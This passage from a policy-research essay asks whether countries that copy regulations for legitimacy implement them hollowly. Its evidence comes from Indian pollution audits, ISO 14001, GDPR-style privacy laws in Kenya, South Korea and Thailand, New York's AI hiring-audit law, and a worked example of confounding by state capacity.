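The reform combined several changes, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but Duflo and colleagues did not randomise its timing. They estimated benefits of about $7,300 per plant and costs of $1,300, but warned that these figures rest on strong assumptions. Over a longer period, auditors and the engineers who checked them might have learned to collude.

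### Certificates without change

Companies can copy environmental rules voluntarily. ISO 14001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its effect on the environment. It covers practices such as written goals, procedures and internal checks, but sets no limit on emissions. An outside auditor certifies that the organisation meets the standard, and the organisation chooses and pays that auditor, as the Gujarat plants did.

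In 2011 Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann argued that companies seeking a certificate for legitimacy may not follow the standard closely enough to improve their environmental performance. Their data on individual facilities supported the idea that the quality of implementation affects performance. Customers who see only the certificate cannot tell how well a facility has implemented the standard. This resembles the argument that AI rules adopted for legitimacy will be implemented only superficially. But the finding concerns whether implementation affects performance, and the dispute is over whether motive affects implementation.

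Other research on the standard leaves the same gap. Delmas and Montes Sancho (2011) studied adoption, asking which institutional factors help ISO 14001 spread and whether those factors change between the early and later phases. Boiral (2007) studied practice inside nine certified organisations and found that managers' statements about the system did not match how people behaved, and that the organisations had adapted the standard to their own aims and constraints rather than becoming more alike. He explicitly set aside where the managers' beliefs about the standard had come from.

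### What carries over to AI

The lesson about auditors applies most directly to AI. The EU AI Act generally lets a provider choose the independent body that assesses its system. The same conflict of interest could arise under any law that requires outside audits, such as Illinois's law for developers of the most capable models. A regulator could assign auditors and pay them from a common fund without settling the harder technical questions about AI.

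The repeat readings are harder to apply to AI. In Gujarat, two teams could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same equipment, and the law set a limit. Some AI harms can be checked in a similar way. If a hiring system wrongly rejects more women than men, a second team with the same version of the system and the same test cases should get nearly the same figure as the first. But nobody can measure in this way the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon, or whether a chatbot gradually makes its users more dependent on it. Even if an auditor reports honestly on the tests a developer ran, the regulator may still not know whether the danger has fallen. Auditors also can't be paid for accuracy when there is no second reading to compare with the first.

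AI rules may also get less of the public pressure that helped India's air rules. People in Delhi could see and smell the polluted air, and they knew that everyone else was breathing it. Someone whom a hiring system unfairly rejects may not know why, or that the same thing happened to hundreds of others, and so is unlikely to go to court. A highly visible accident could increase the pressure.

Greenstone and Hanna could judge the converter rule only because India had started measuring air pollution in 1987, eight years before the rule began. Without those readings, they would not have known that pollution in the affected cities had been rising. The EU's duties for listed high-risk AI uses begin in December 2027, so authorities have about a year to start recording the error rates and complaints that a later evaluation would need.

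## Evidence from data-protection law

Data-protection laws, also called privacy laws, govern how organisations collect, use and share information about people. They allow a fuller test of the argument than environmental laws do, because researchers have studied both why countries adopted them and what happened afterwards.

### Laws and regulators

Sweden passed the first national privacy law in 1973. By March 2025, 172 countries had one (Greenleaf, *172 countries with data privacy laws*, 2025). An average of 3.3 countries a year have passed their first privacy law since 1973, but the average since 2020 is 5.4. So few countries remain without one that Greenleaf's *Global data privacy laws 2025* (2025) rates revisions of existing laws as more important than new laws, for the first time in nine surveys.

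Some of these countries have a law but no regulator. *Global Data Privacy 2021* (Greenleaf, 2021) found that 145 countries had data-protection laws. Of these, 133 provided for a specialised regulator, but only about 120 had set one up. In Africa today, a similar share of the countries with laws have a regulator. *Data Governance Across Africa* (CIPIT, 2026), a dashboard from a Kenyan research centre, counts 44 countries with laws and 37 with operating regulators.

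Data-protection regulators vary widely in size and activity. The Global Privacy Assembly's *2023 GPA Census* (2024) drew replies from 78 of the assembly's 137 member authorities. The respondents had 124 staff on average, but 42% had fewer than 50, and the most common budget range was under $1 million a year. In 2022, 23 of them accepted fewer than 50 cases for investigation, while five accepted at least 10,000. About 74% impose fines.

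Independence is harder to measure. The executive directly appoints the heads of 55% of these regulators, and 96% receive money from the government's budget. Neither fact proves that a regulator takes orders from the government, since a head with a fixed term may be hard to dismiss. But according to IAPP's *Evaluating African nations' comprehensive privacy laws and their implementation*, the digital rights group Access Now named lack of independence and the number of exemptions in the laws as the two main obstacles to implementation in Africa.

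These figures give a rough idea of how many privacy laws have an active regulator. If 83% of countries with a law have a regulator, as in 2021, and 74% of regulators impose fines, then about 61% of countries with a law have a regulator that imposes fines. The true share may well be lower, because regulators that answer international surveys are probably among the more active. However, some countries leave fines to the courts, so a regulator that imposes none may still be active.

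### Why privacy laws spread

Many newer data-protection laws borrow from the GDPR, the EU privacy law that has applied since May 2018. Greenleaf's *EU AI Act* calls such borrowing "legislative emulation", but the term refers to a law's contents, whatever the adopter's motive.

One motive for passing laws similar to the EU's is to obtain an adequacy decision. The European Commission can declare that another country protects personal data well enough for companies to send Europeans' data there without further safeguards. Without such a decision, companies need another legal basis, such as standard contract clauses. According to the Commission's *Adequacy decisions*, the Commission proposes a decision, the European Data Protection Board (which brings together the national regulators) gives an opinion, representatives of the member states approve the decision, and the Commission adopts it. The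 Commission must then review it periodically.

By the definitions used here, adequacy is mainly coercion, because a stronger party attaches a reward to adoption. It also involves some competition among countries that want to process Europeans' data. Brazil's decision, for example, took effect in January 2026 as part of a wider trade partnership, as Duball reports in *Brazil, EU finalize adequacy agreement*. Adequacy is not pure emulation, because the government gains something more concrete than a good reputation. It is not pure learning either, because a government can want the reward without believing that the law will protect its own citizens. Some learning does take place, since officials who negotiate with the Commission for years find out in detail how the EU's rules work.

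The reward of an EU adequacy decision cannot explain every adoption. Brazil's decision was the seventeenth, and one of the others covers an international organisation, the European Patent Office's parent body. About 140 countries outside the EU's data area have privacy laws, so at most about one in nine has a decision. Others may have legislated in the hope of getting one. No African country had an adequacy decision by July 2026, but Raji, Wilder and colleagues (2025), in *An assessment of the enforcement mechanisms in African data protection laws*, note that the EU's earlier restrictions on data transfers influenced African laws. They also describe older ties. Cape Verde modelled Africa's first privacy law on that of Portugal, its former colonial ruler, and France helped French-speaking countries write theirs.

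Corning (2024), in *The diffusion of data privacy laws in Southeast Asia*, looked for learning in a region where several countries had recently passed or revised laws along the lines of the GDPR. Corning separates "scripting", the drafting of a law's text, from "problematisation", how people come to see something as a problem that needs a law. Research on scripting alone finds the EU's influence everywhere. When Corning looked at problematisation, domestic causes became more prominent. People were doing more of their business online, and growing threats to data security increased local demand for regulation.

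This is good evidence against the idea that these governments wanted privacy laws merely to look European, but it is not quite evidence of learning in the sense used here. A government whose hospital records have leaked has learned that it has a problem, but it may then take the EU's text because it has seen that the text works, because it admires the EU, or because a ready-made text saves time. Further evidence against emulation as the main explanation comes from a master's thesis on the same region, in which Gomes concluded that competition and learning mattered more.

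Governments also had little evidence about outcomes to learn from. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) reports that nobody had previously brought together the empirical research on EU data-protection law, although the EU's first such law dates from 1995. By 2023, well over a hundred countries had copied or adapted some version of privacy law. Most may have learned about its design, but very few can have systematically examined its outcomes.

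The first premise of the argument about AI rules looks doubtful for privacy law. Emulation surely helped privacy laws spread, but so did trade rewards, colonial ties and local data leaks, and nobody has shown that emulation accounts for most adoptions.

### Kenya, South Korea and Thailand

*When Data Protection Fails to Protect* (2026), a study of Bangladesh, observes that earlier research shows copied privacy frameworks often work poorly in new settings but gives limited insight into why. The records of particular regulators help a little to explain this. The table gives dates for three adopters and counts a regulator as working once it had a head and could enforce the law.

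| Country | Statute | Working regulator | Interval | A notable early penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | November 2019 | November 2020 | 1 year | Phone maker Oppo, 2022 |
| South Korea | March 2011 | August 2020 | 9 years | Google and Meta, 2022 |
| Thailand | May 2019 | 2022 | About 3 years | An online retailer, 2024 |

Kenya's regulator started quickly but grew slowly. Its annual report, published with the Kenyan Office of the Auditor-General's *Report of the Auditor-General on Office of the Data Protection Commissioner* (2025), lists ten senior officials under the data commissioner in June 2025. Only one had been in post before June 2022, so the office may have needed about two years to fill its top jobs. In the year to June 2025, the office had 860 million shillings (about $6.7 million) and spent nearly all of it, although the Treasury released the money late. It registered 6,965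 organisations, reviewed 76 impact assessments and carried out 46 audits or inspections.

Figures from allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) show what became of the complaints the office had received by January 2026. The categories can overlap.

| Outcome | Number | Share of 9,061 complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Formal determinations | 357 | 3.9% |
| Compensation orders | 184 | 2.0% |
| Enforcement notices | 134 | 1.5% |
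| Settled by alternative dispute resolution | 84 | 0.9% |
| Penalty notices | 20 | 0.2% |

The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner reports that it resolved every data-breach complaint in its last financial year, so most complaints presumably ended without a formal ruling. Fines are small, with a maximum of 5 million shillings (about $39,000). The office's *Global Awards Entry Form 2025* (2025) lists three penalties totalling 9.4 million shillings among its achievements. More than 15,000 organisations now hold registration certificates, but at 46 audits a year the office would need over 300 years to audit each of them once.

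Kenya's law has clearly had practical effects. In 2021 the High Court stopped the rollout of a digital identity card until the government had carried out the impact assessment that the law requires. The compensation orders also gave 184 people a remedy that the previous law did not. The regulator's weaknesses are mostly too few inspections, late funding and a low cap on fines. None of these is obviously a failure to understand the law, and the regulator seems to understand it fairly well, since it wrote eight sets of guidance in a year on subjects such as biometric and children's data.

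Other African countries show the same mixture. Raji and colleagues examined 20 laws and found that all of them provide for a regulator, fines and criminal penalties, but that fines in Africa usually come to less than $1 million. The main exception is the $220 million fine that Nigeria's competition and consumer agency imposed on Meta. Uganda won its first criminal conviction under its privacy law in July 2025, against a director of a digital lender, according to WeeTracker's *Africa Data Watchdogs Hand Down Fines, Prison Terms As Enforcement Ramps Up* (2026).

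South Korea is the clearest case of a privacy law that became effective after a slow start. The country had a data-protection commission from 2011, but ministries and other agencies held most of the enforcement powers. According to the National Law Review, the government set up a task force in 2015 to prepare for an EU adequacy decision. A 2020 reform turned the commission into an independent regulator that could investigate and punish, and it began work that August with about 150 staff. The *Korea-EU Joint Press Statement on adopting the preliminary adequacy decision* (Yoon and Reynders, 2021) cited the commission's stronger powers when it announced that the adequacy talks had succeeded.

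The regulator then used those powers to fine Google and Meta a total of about 100 billion won (some $70 million) in 2022 and the mobile operator SK Telecom about 135 billion won in 2025. The European Commission says it analysed Korean practice as well as Korean law before approving the country in December 2021, and it kept the decision in force after a review in July 2026.

The EU's reward was probably one cause of the reform, but not the only one, because the same package of laws also made it easier for Korean companies to use data with the names removed. The outcome is still a problem for the argument about AI rules, because South Korea's enforcement improved after it changed its regulator partly to satisfy a foreign power, which is neither learning nor a sincere wish to protect privacy. The reward helped because the Commission examined the regulator as well as the law. If it had only compared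 legal texts, South Korea could have qualified without the reform.

Even so, better enforcement did not stop a wave of large data breaches in South Korea in 2025. MLex's *Wave of data breaches forces South Korea to rethink privacy enforcement* notes that the companies' security certificates offered little reassurance afterwards. Some of the protections the Commission negotiated, such as a way for Europeans to complain about unlawful access by Korean authorities, also cover only data from Europe. An adequacy decision therefore doesn't show that a country's own residents are equally well protected.

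Greenleaf and Suriyawongkul (*Thailand*, 2020) described Thailand's 2019 act as Asia's first explicitly GDPR-based law and thought it might become one of the strongest in the region. The government postponed it twice during the pandemic, and it took full effect in June 2022. The regulator imposed its first large fine, 7 million baht (about $200,000), in August 2024. As recently as February 2026, a researcher for the think tank LIRNEasia wrote that government agencies were confused about what they could disclose, because the privacy law is hard to reconcile with older laws on open government.

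Of the three countries' problems, the Thai confusion looks most like what the argument predicts, a borrowed rule that nobody fully fitted to local law. But European officials also have to balance privacy against public access to documents, and they have had decades to get used to doing so.

### Enforcement inside the EU

Europe's own record with the GDPR is mixed. Copying would be a more obvious explanation for the law's spread if it were strictly enforced in Europe and ignored elsewhere. European regulators had imposed €7.1 billion in fines by January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *GDPR Fines and Data Breach Survey 2026* (2026), and organisations were reporting an average of 443 data breaches a day, up from 363 a year earlier. The rise could mean more breaches or more honest reporting.

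A few very large cases make up most of that money. The Austrian campaign group noyb calculated from official figures for 2018 to 2023 that an average of 1.3% of cases before EU regulators ended in a fine. That is hardly strict enforcement, though it is higher than Kenya's 0.2%, which counts cases differently. Website compliance was also poor. In 2020 Midas Nouwens and colleagues examined the consent pop-ups on 680 popular British sites, which were then subject to the GDPR, and found that only 11.8% met the law's minimum requirements.

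The fiercest dispute is about Ireland. In cross-border EU cases, the regulator in the country of a company's main European base takes the lead, and Meta, Google, Apple and TikTok all have theirs in Ireland. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated that 98% of the major cases referred to Ireland were unresolved. The Irish regulator disputed the figure and argued that big cases need careful procedure to survive in court. The European Parliament was unconvinced and asked the Commission to take legal action against Ireland.

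Ireland has since imposed more than half of all GDPR fines by value, but partly because other countries' regulators required larger fines than it had proposed. It proposed fining WhatsApp at most €50 million, but raised the fine to €225 million after the European Data Protection Board intervened. In 2022 it proposed that Meta suspend its transfers of data to the United States but pay no fine. The board required a fine, and in 2023 Ireland fined Meta €1.2 billion, the largest penalty under the GDPR. Irish law prevents the regulator from collecting a fine until a court confirms it, and companies have appealed against the biggest ones. In 2025 the EU adopted deadlines for cross-border investigations that apply from 2027.

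Ireland helped to make the GDPR, so emulation or a failure to understand a foreign rule cannot explain its early record. A more likely explanation is that a small country had to police some of its largest taxpayers with a regulator that was tiny until the mid-2010s. Countries that copy the GDPR can have similar conflicts of interest, but they cannot copy the board, because it consists of other countries' regulators. If a regulator in Kenya or Thailand is weak, no group of foreign regulators has the legal power to overrule it.

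### Paperwork and practice inside companies

Regulators see mainly documents, so the effect of a privacy law depends heavily on what companies do in practice. For *Industry Unbound* (2021), the American legal scholar Ari Waldman interviewed engineers, lawyers and privacy staff at technology companies. The companies had privacy officers, training courses and impact assessments. But the assessments often became short checklists, lawyers treated privacy largely as a risk of being sued, and the engineers who designed products had little contact with the privacy team.

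Waldman had earlier extended Edelman's idea of symbolic compliance to privacy in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020). The article describes a growing market in software that vendors promise will make a company compliant. The vendors' engineers decide what the law requires and build their interpretation into the product, so a company can buy a complete set of records without anyone there thinking much about its customers' privacy.

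Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan had reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Privacy on the Ground* (2015). They interviewed leading corporate privacy officers in the United States and four European countries before the GDPR. In the United States and Germany, they found senior people who helped shape new products and had colleagues inside the business units. In France and Spain, where the law required more registrations and approvals, privacy staff had less influence and spent more time on forms.

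Waldman, like Edelman, thinks that vague duties let companies decide what counts as compliance. Bamberger and Mulligan disagree. They think that vagueness led American companies to hire experts and take their advice, because a regulator with broad powers might punish them for something that no checklist covered. Their explanation depends on companies fearing the regulator, since otherwise a vague duty gives them no reason to do more than fill in the forms.

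Much of the disagreement about practice probably arises because the researchers interviewed different people. Bamberger and Mulligan chose privacy officers regarded as leaders in the field, who are likely to run better programmes than most and to think well of them. Waldman also talked to engineers, who see what reaches the product. A company can have an influential privacy officer and still have engineers who have barely heard of the officer's policies. Neither study measured whether people's data was any safer, so we can't tell from either how far these programmes fall short of the law's purpose.

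Companies may not keep investing in this work. ISACA (2026), an association for IT auditors, surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals and found that the median privacy team had five people, down from eight a year earlier. A different mix of respondents could explain part of the drop, and better software could explain some of the rest.

### Privacy regulators as AI regulators

AI laws often make these same privacy regulators responsible for AI, and many have already begun working on it. In 2025 the Global Privacy Assembly adopted resolutions on the use of personal data to train AI models and on human oversight of AI decisions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *GPA 2025* (2025). Tech Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa* (2026) reports that Nigeria's regulator has recommended, among other things, a legal framework for high-impact AI.

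Giving AI enforcement to an existing data-protection regulator can save years of waiting for a new office to open, because the regulator already has investigators, legal powers and a way to handle complaints. But an office that can manage 46 audits a year has little spare capacity, and checking how an AI system was tested takes skills that most privacy lawyers lack. A government could announce an AI regulator on the day its law passes by adding a line to an existing agency's duties, so new posts and money in the next budget would be a better sign of commitment.

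Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, suggests that many countries may lack the technical and legal expertise to apply the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, and that this may prevent them from copying it. The history of privacy law gives reason to doubt that a lack of expertise would prevent copying. Countries passed privacy laws before they had regulators, let alone experienced ones, and the shortage later led to delays and few inspections.

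The AI Act also has no equivalent of an adequacy decision, as Siegmann and Anderljung expected. This gives governments one less practical reason to copy it, so emulation probably accounts for a larger share of adoptions than it did for privacy laws. The Commission will not examine the regulators of governments that do copy the Act, the way it examined South Korea's before granting adequacy.

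## Whether the reason for adoption predicts hollow implementation

The argument's second and third premises are that emulators lack understanding and that this lack makes implementation hollow. If both are true, adopters who learned should implement rules better than adopters who emulated. Few environmental or privacy researchers recorded both the motive for adoption and the outcome, but research on city governments, hospitals and legal codes comes somewhat closer to testing this.

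### Early and late adopters

Some of the best-known evidence uses the date of adoption as a stand-in for the reason. In a 1983 paper, the sociologists Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker studied how American cities adopted civil-service procedures between 1880 and 1935. These procedures fill city jobs by merit instead of political favour. Where the state did not require the reform, a city's characteristics predicted whether it adopted early but not whether it adopted late. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that cities adopting before about 1915 were mostly solving their own problems, while later ones followed because the procedures had become a normal part of respectable city government.

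Their data could also reflect learning. By 1915 a city could look at thirty years of experience elsewhere and decide that the reform would help almost any city. *Urban Armageddon or Politics as Usual*, a later analysis of 252 cities between 1900 and 1940, also found that local and state factors largely determined when and where reform happened. These included a city's size, its share of foreign-born residents and how it held elections. But the period includes some early adopters, so these factors may still have become less important over time.

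Tolbert and Zucker also studied only adoption, so their data would look the same whether a city held honest examinations or went on hiring the mayor's friends. *Bureaucracy, Infrastructure, and Economic Growth* looked for practical effects and found that cities that adopted civil service later devoted a larger share of their spending to roads and sewers, as one would expect if professional officials plan further ahead than political appointees. That average could hide some late adopters that changed nothing. But if most late adopters only wanted respectability, many of them probably got a working reform too.

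*Customization Or Conformity* (Westphal, Gulati and Shortell, 1997) uses surveys and records from more than 2,700 American hospitals to study how they used total quality management once they had adopted it. In this approach, staff measure their own work and continually improve it. Early adopters adapted the programme to their needs to become more efficient. Later adopters took the standard version and gained legitimacy from it. This fits the argument about AI rules well, if the later hospitals were emulating.

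They may not have been. A hospital that adopted late may have had fewer managers free to redesign the programme, or may have bought it from consultants who by then sold a single package. Either would produce a standard programme whatever the hospital's motive.

In 2009, Mark Kennedy and Peer Fiss returned to quality management in American hospitals and found that the desires for efficiency and legitimacy coexisted, disputing the idea that hospitals wanted only one or the other. Early adopters wanted both to perform better and to look better. An AI developer might likewise publish a safety framework both because it expects the tests to catch dangerous models and because it wants regulators to think well of it. Labeling that developer either a learner or an emulator would lose information, so researchers would do better to rate the strength of each motive separately.

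The Ford School's *Health policy diffusion both horizontal and vertical* (2010), a university's summary of Charles Shipan's research, is weak evidence that emulators soon abandon what they copy. It reports that antismoking policies tended to be short-lived where cities had imitated larger ones, but cities rarely repealed these laws. The report probably reflects a confusion with Shipan and Volden's finding that larger cities' influence was short-lived.

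### The transplant effect

Evidence on whole legal systems bears more directly on understanding. *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard, 2001) classified 49 countries by how they acquired their formal legal order, mostly in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Ten had developed it largely themselves, and 39 had received it from abroad. The paper classed 11 of the recipients as "receptive" because they had adapted the foreign law to local conditions or because their people already knew its basic principles, and the other 28 as "unreceptive".

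Japan and Colombia illustrate the difference. Japan's early drafts of its civil code followed French law, but after extensive comparison it chose a mainly German model and left room for local custom. Colombia copied Spain's commercial code of 1829 almost blindly, but dropped a rule, then common in Europe, that new corporations needed state approval. When it amended the code at the end of the century, copying Chile, it made approval compulsory, although most other countries had relaxed the requirement by then. The legislative records contain no reason for either change.

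Berkowitz and colleagues then compared the countries on "legality", an index that combines ratings from 1980 to 1995 of the courts, the rule of law, corruption, and the risks that a government will seize property or break contracts. Unreceptive countries scored 0.70 standard deviations lower than countries that had developed their own law, after controlling for membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and for whether their law was of English, French, German or Scandinavian type. Receptive countries did not differ significantly from those that had developed their own. With different ratings from 1997–98, the unreceptive countries' shortfall was 0.87 standard deviations.

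Their explanation for this "transplant effect" resembles the third premise. Judges and lawyers who apply a rule need to understand the idea behind it as well as its wording. Even a ban on stealing raises hard questions where people hold land in common. If nobody can make sense of an imported law, people avoid the courts, and there is little demand for better ones.

Receptiveness is different from motive, however. Australia counts as receptive because British settlers brought their law with them, and many unreceptive countries received theirs through colonisation. In both cases, the population did not choose a foreign law after studying its results or admiring its source. Even Japan, the model of careful borrowing, had a strong reason to impress foreigners, because it wanted Western powers to give up their citizens' special legal privileges there. This suggests that a government can study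 a law closely even when it adopts it largely to impress others. The transplant effect therefore supports the third premise but provides little evidence about the second.

The effect of a poor transplant is also hard to separate from the effects of wealth and strong government. Of the 21 countries that were receptive or had developed their own law, 18 belonged to the OECD by 1994, compared with only 4 of the 28 unreceptive countries. Distinguishing the effect of a poor transplant from that of OECD membership therefore depends heavily on seven exceptions. Berkowitz and colleagues reply that membership was not just a measure of income in their analysis, and that a bad transplant may itself have kept countries poor and out of the OECD. That is possible, but they had no data on how well each country's institutions worked before it received foreign law. Honest officials and effective courts are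 also a large part of capacity, so the study may partly be using capacity to explain itself.

### Capacity as a rival explanation

Research on treaties gives capacity a larger role. Cole (2015), in *Mind the Gap*, asked whether governments break the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights because they are unable to keep it, whereas most earlier researchers had blamed unwillingness or weak enforcement. Countries with more effective bureaucracies complied better with both the treaty's civil and political rights and its protections against abuses such as torture. A government may sincerely promise to end beatings in police stations but have no means of supervising its police. *Domestic Capacity and the Implementation Gap in Regional Trade Agreements* similarly suggests that many trade agreements deliver little because some members have a weak rule of law and poor infrastructure.

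Motive may still matter despite Cole's result. Anaya Muñoz and Murdie argue in *The Will and the Way* that a government needs both willingness and capacity to improve its human-rights record. But willingness to carry out a rule is different from the reason for adopting it. A government that joined a treaty to resemble its neighbours may be willing to comply, especially if the neighbours do.

*Ratification, Reporting and Rights* (Creamer and Simmons, 2015) provides some evidence that emulation can encourage countries at least to report on implementation. Countries that have joined the UN convention against torture are supposed to report on how they apply it. Whether they did so depended heavily on what neighbouring countries did, as well as on their own commitment to human rights and their institutional capacity. If a group of countries copied an AI law and one of them began publishing serious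 inspection reports, the others might copy those too.

### How capacity can look like motive

Even a large difference in implementation between learners and emulators would not prove that the reason for adoption matters. Suppose 100 governments adopt the same AI rule. Of the 50 with high capacity, 40 learned and 10 emulated; of the 50 with low capacity, 10 learned and 40 emulated. Suppose also that 80% of high-capacity governments and 30% of low-capacity ones implement the rule properly, whatever their reason for adopting it.

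| | Learners who implement | Emulators who implement |
|---|---|---|
| High capacity | 32 of 40 (80%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Low capacity | 3 of 10 (30%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| All | 35 of 50 (70%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |

A researcher who saw only the bottom row would find learners 30 percentage points more likely to implement the rule, and might advise governments to learn before they adopt. That advice would not improve implementation. The difference is an example of confounding, in which a third factor, here capacity, influences both the supposed cause and the result.

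Comparing governments of equal capacity solves the problem only if the researcher can measure capacity well. Suppose the researcher puts one government in five in the wrong group. Among those labelled high-capacity, 77% of learners and 55% of emulators would implement the rule. Among those labelled low-capacity, the figures would be 55% and 33%. About 22 points of the false gap would remain in each group despite the control for capacity. Errors of this size are plausible, because national ratings of bureaucratic quality are rough and are a poor guide to the office that has to enforce an AI law.

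A researcher can also make the opposite mistake and adjust away a real benefit of learning. A government that studies a rule carefully may discover that it needs engineers and hire them. If the researcher measures capacity after that and adjusts for it, the benefit of those engineers won't be credited to learning, even though learning led to the hiring. Researchers should therefore measure capacity before adoption.

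It is uncertain how strongly capacity and learning go together in practice. They seemed to in Shipan and Volden's study of American cities, but *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (DellaVigna and Kim, 2025) examined 602 state policies from the past seven decades and found that measures of state capacity did not predict which states introduced new policies. That makes it less likely that early adopters are simply the more capable ones, at least among American states. The finding doesn't settle who learns, however, because countries differ far more in capacity than American states do, and a state that acts first cannot have learned from others' results.

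### A home-grown rule with little visible compliance

New York City's Local Law 144 shows that a rule can look hollow without being copied. The city passed it in 2021 to regulate software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. According to the enforcing agency's page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit has been published, and candidates have been notified. Enforcement began in July 2023. The law was the world's first to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms, so the city had no earlier version to emulate.

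In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%). The rest did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and the law gives employers considerable discretion to decide whether it covers their tools. Outsiders cannot tell an employer that decided its tool was exempt from one that ignored the law, because neither publishes anything. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

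The agency in charge also had trouble telling them apart. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the agency had found one. The Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), attributes part of the difficulty to employers that disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit. As a result, applicants often did not know that software had screened them.

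The audits that employers did publish may not be very informative either. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules specify what an audit must report but leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor may also leave out data from certain periods if the published results disclose the omission. Two honest auditors could therefore reach different figures for the same tool.

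These faults arose because New York wrote a law that largely lets employers decide whether it covers them, then relied on an agency that could not find those who decided wrongly. None of them comes from misunderstanding a foreign rule. The case doesn't refute the third premise, which allows for other causes of hollow implementation. But it does mean that researchers cannot treat a hollow copy as evidence against copying unless they know how often home-grown rules are hollow too, and one city is not enough to estimate that rate.

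New York also shows how implementation can change while the reason for adoption stays the same. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the agency agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. By November 2026 it had a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) warned companies to expect tougher enforcement in general. If more employers now publish audits, the city's reason for adopting the law in 2021 cannot explain the increase.

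### Understanding gained after adoption

The second premise may be true of governments when they adopt a rule but wrong five years later. South Korea's privacy regulator, for example, took nine years to gain real powers. Officials can learn a rule by applying it, and campaigners or courts can force a government to take seriously a rule it adopted for show.

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, tested a version of this idea on 153 countries from 1976 to 1999. They rated each country every year on a scale from 1 (terror that reached the whole population) to 5 (rare repression). They related these ratings to how many of the six main UN human-rights treaties the country had ratified and how many international non-governmental organisations its citizens belonged to. They controlled for the country's past record, wealth, trade, population and level of democracy.

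Countries that had ratified more of the six human rights treaties treated their people slightly worse. Guatemala ratified all six between 1982 and 1992, yet its violations reached an extreme in 1994 and 1995. By contrast, countries with more links to international organisations treated their people better. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui call this the "paradox of empty promises", in which governments ratify treaties for show but help to make human rights a worldwide standard, which campaigners then use against those governments.

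The second half of the paradox would be good news about copied AI laws, but the evidence for it is incomplete. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui expected campaigners to influence governments whether or not those governments had ratified a treaty, and their main analysis did not test whether links to campaigners helped more in countries that had ratified one. The benefit may therefore have come from the campaigners alone. The harmful effect of treaties is also uncertain, because it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for differences between years.

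The apparent failure of treaties to improve human rights may even be an illusion. *The Changing Standard of Accountability* (Fariss 2017) argues that human rights monitors have become stricter, so a country that improves can receive the same rating as before. After correcting for this, Fariss found that countries that had ratified treaties respected human rights more. Simmons's *Mobilizing for Human Rights* also concludes that ratification improves practice on average, and that most governments that ratify are not hoping to escape pressure to comply. Similarly, if an AI regulator gets better at finding faulty hiring systems, recorded violations could rise even as the systems improve.

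In *Justice Lost*, a follow-up on repressive states, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui found that treaties mostly had no effect on the worst governments, even many years later. For AI, the hardest case might be a state that copies limits on surveillance software but is also the main user of it.

Learning after adoption can also lead a government to drop a rule. *Failures* (Volden 2016) examined pairs of American states that had the same welfare-to-work policy between 1997 and 2002. If the policy failed in one state, because few recipients found work or welfare rolls or poverty did not fall, the other state was much more likely to abandon it. A state that had copied the policy without thinking could therefore still correct the mistake.

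That correction again depended on capacity, as Volden found that states with professional legislatures were more likely to learn from failures elsewhere. According to the Batten School's *New Research Confirms States’ Likelihood to Learn From One Another’s Failures*, legislators in the most professional states earned almost $100,000 a year, while those in "citizen legislatures" earned less than $10,000 and presumably had other jobs. Ideology also mattered, since conservative states did not abandon policies at a significant rate after those policies failed in liberal states. Every state could see how many people had found work, whereas a government would have trouble recognising that its AI safety rule was failing.

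### A study that would separate motive from capacity

A convincing test would start with many governments that had adopted the same rule. Before looking at results, researchers would use drafting notes, hearings and impact assessments to rate how far each government learned and how far it emulated. They would measure the staff, budget and powers the enforcing agency had before adoption. They would also test officials' understanding of the rule, perhaps by asking them to apply it to a few difficult cases. Comparing governments of similar capacity would then show whether emulators understand the rule less well than learners, as the second premise requires.

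A few years later, other researchers who did not know the motive ratings would measure implementation. New York's experience shows that official compliance figures would not be enough, so the researchers would check a random sample of AI systems themselves, as engineers rechecked the pollution readings in Gujarat. For companies, they could build on the scores that researchers have given AI developers for keeping their voluntary commitments to the White House. They would repeat the measurements several years later to catch late improvement.

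The most useful governments to study would be capable emulators and poorly resourced learners, because motive and capacity predict different outcomes for them. The invented example had only ten of each. Even with perfect measurements of capacity, a study of those 100 governments would have a margin of error of about 21 percentage points, so it could easily miss a substantial effect of motive. Far fewer than 100 countries have comprehensive AI laws.

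Researchers could get around part of this difficulty by using accidents of timing. Suppose the first thorough evaluation of the EU's high-risk duties appears in March 2030, and some parliaments vote on similar laws that January while others vote in June, because of calendars fixed long before. Only the June group could have learned from the evaluation, and there is no reason to expect the two groups to differ much in capacity. If the June group later implemented its laws better, the chance to learn from results would be a likely cause. Some of the June governments would ignore the evaluation, however, so the comparison would understate the benefit of learning.

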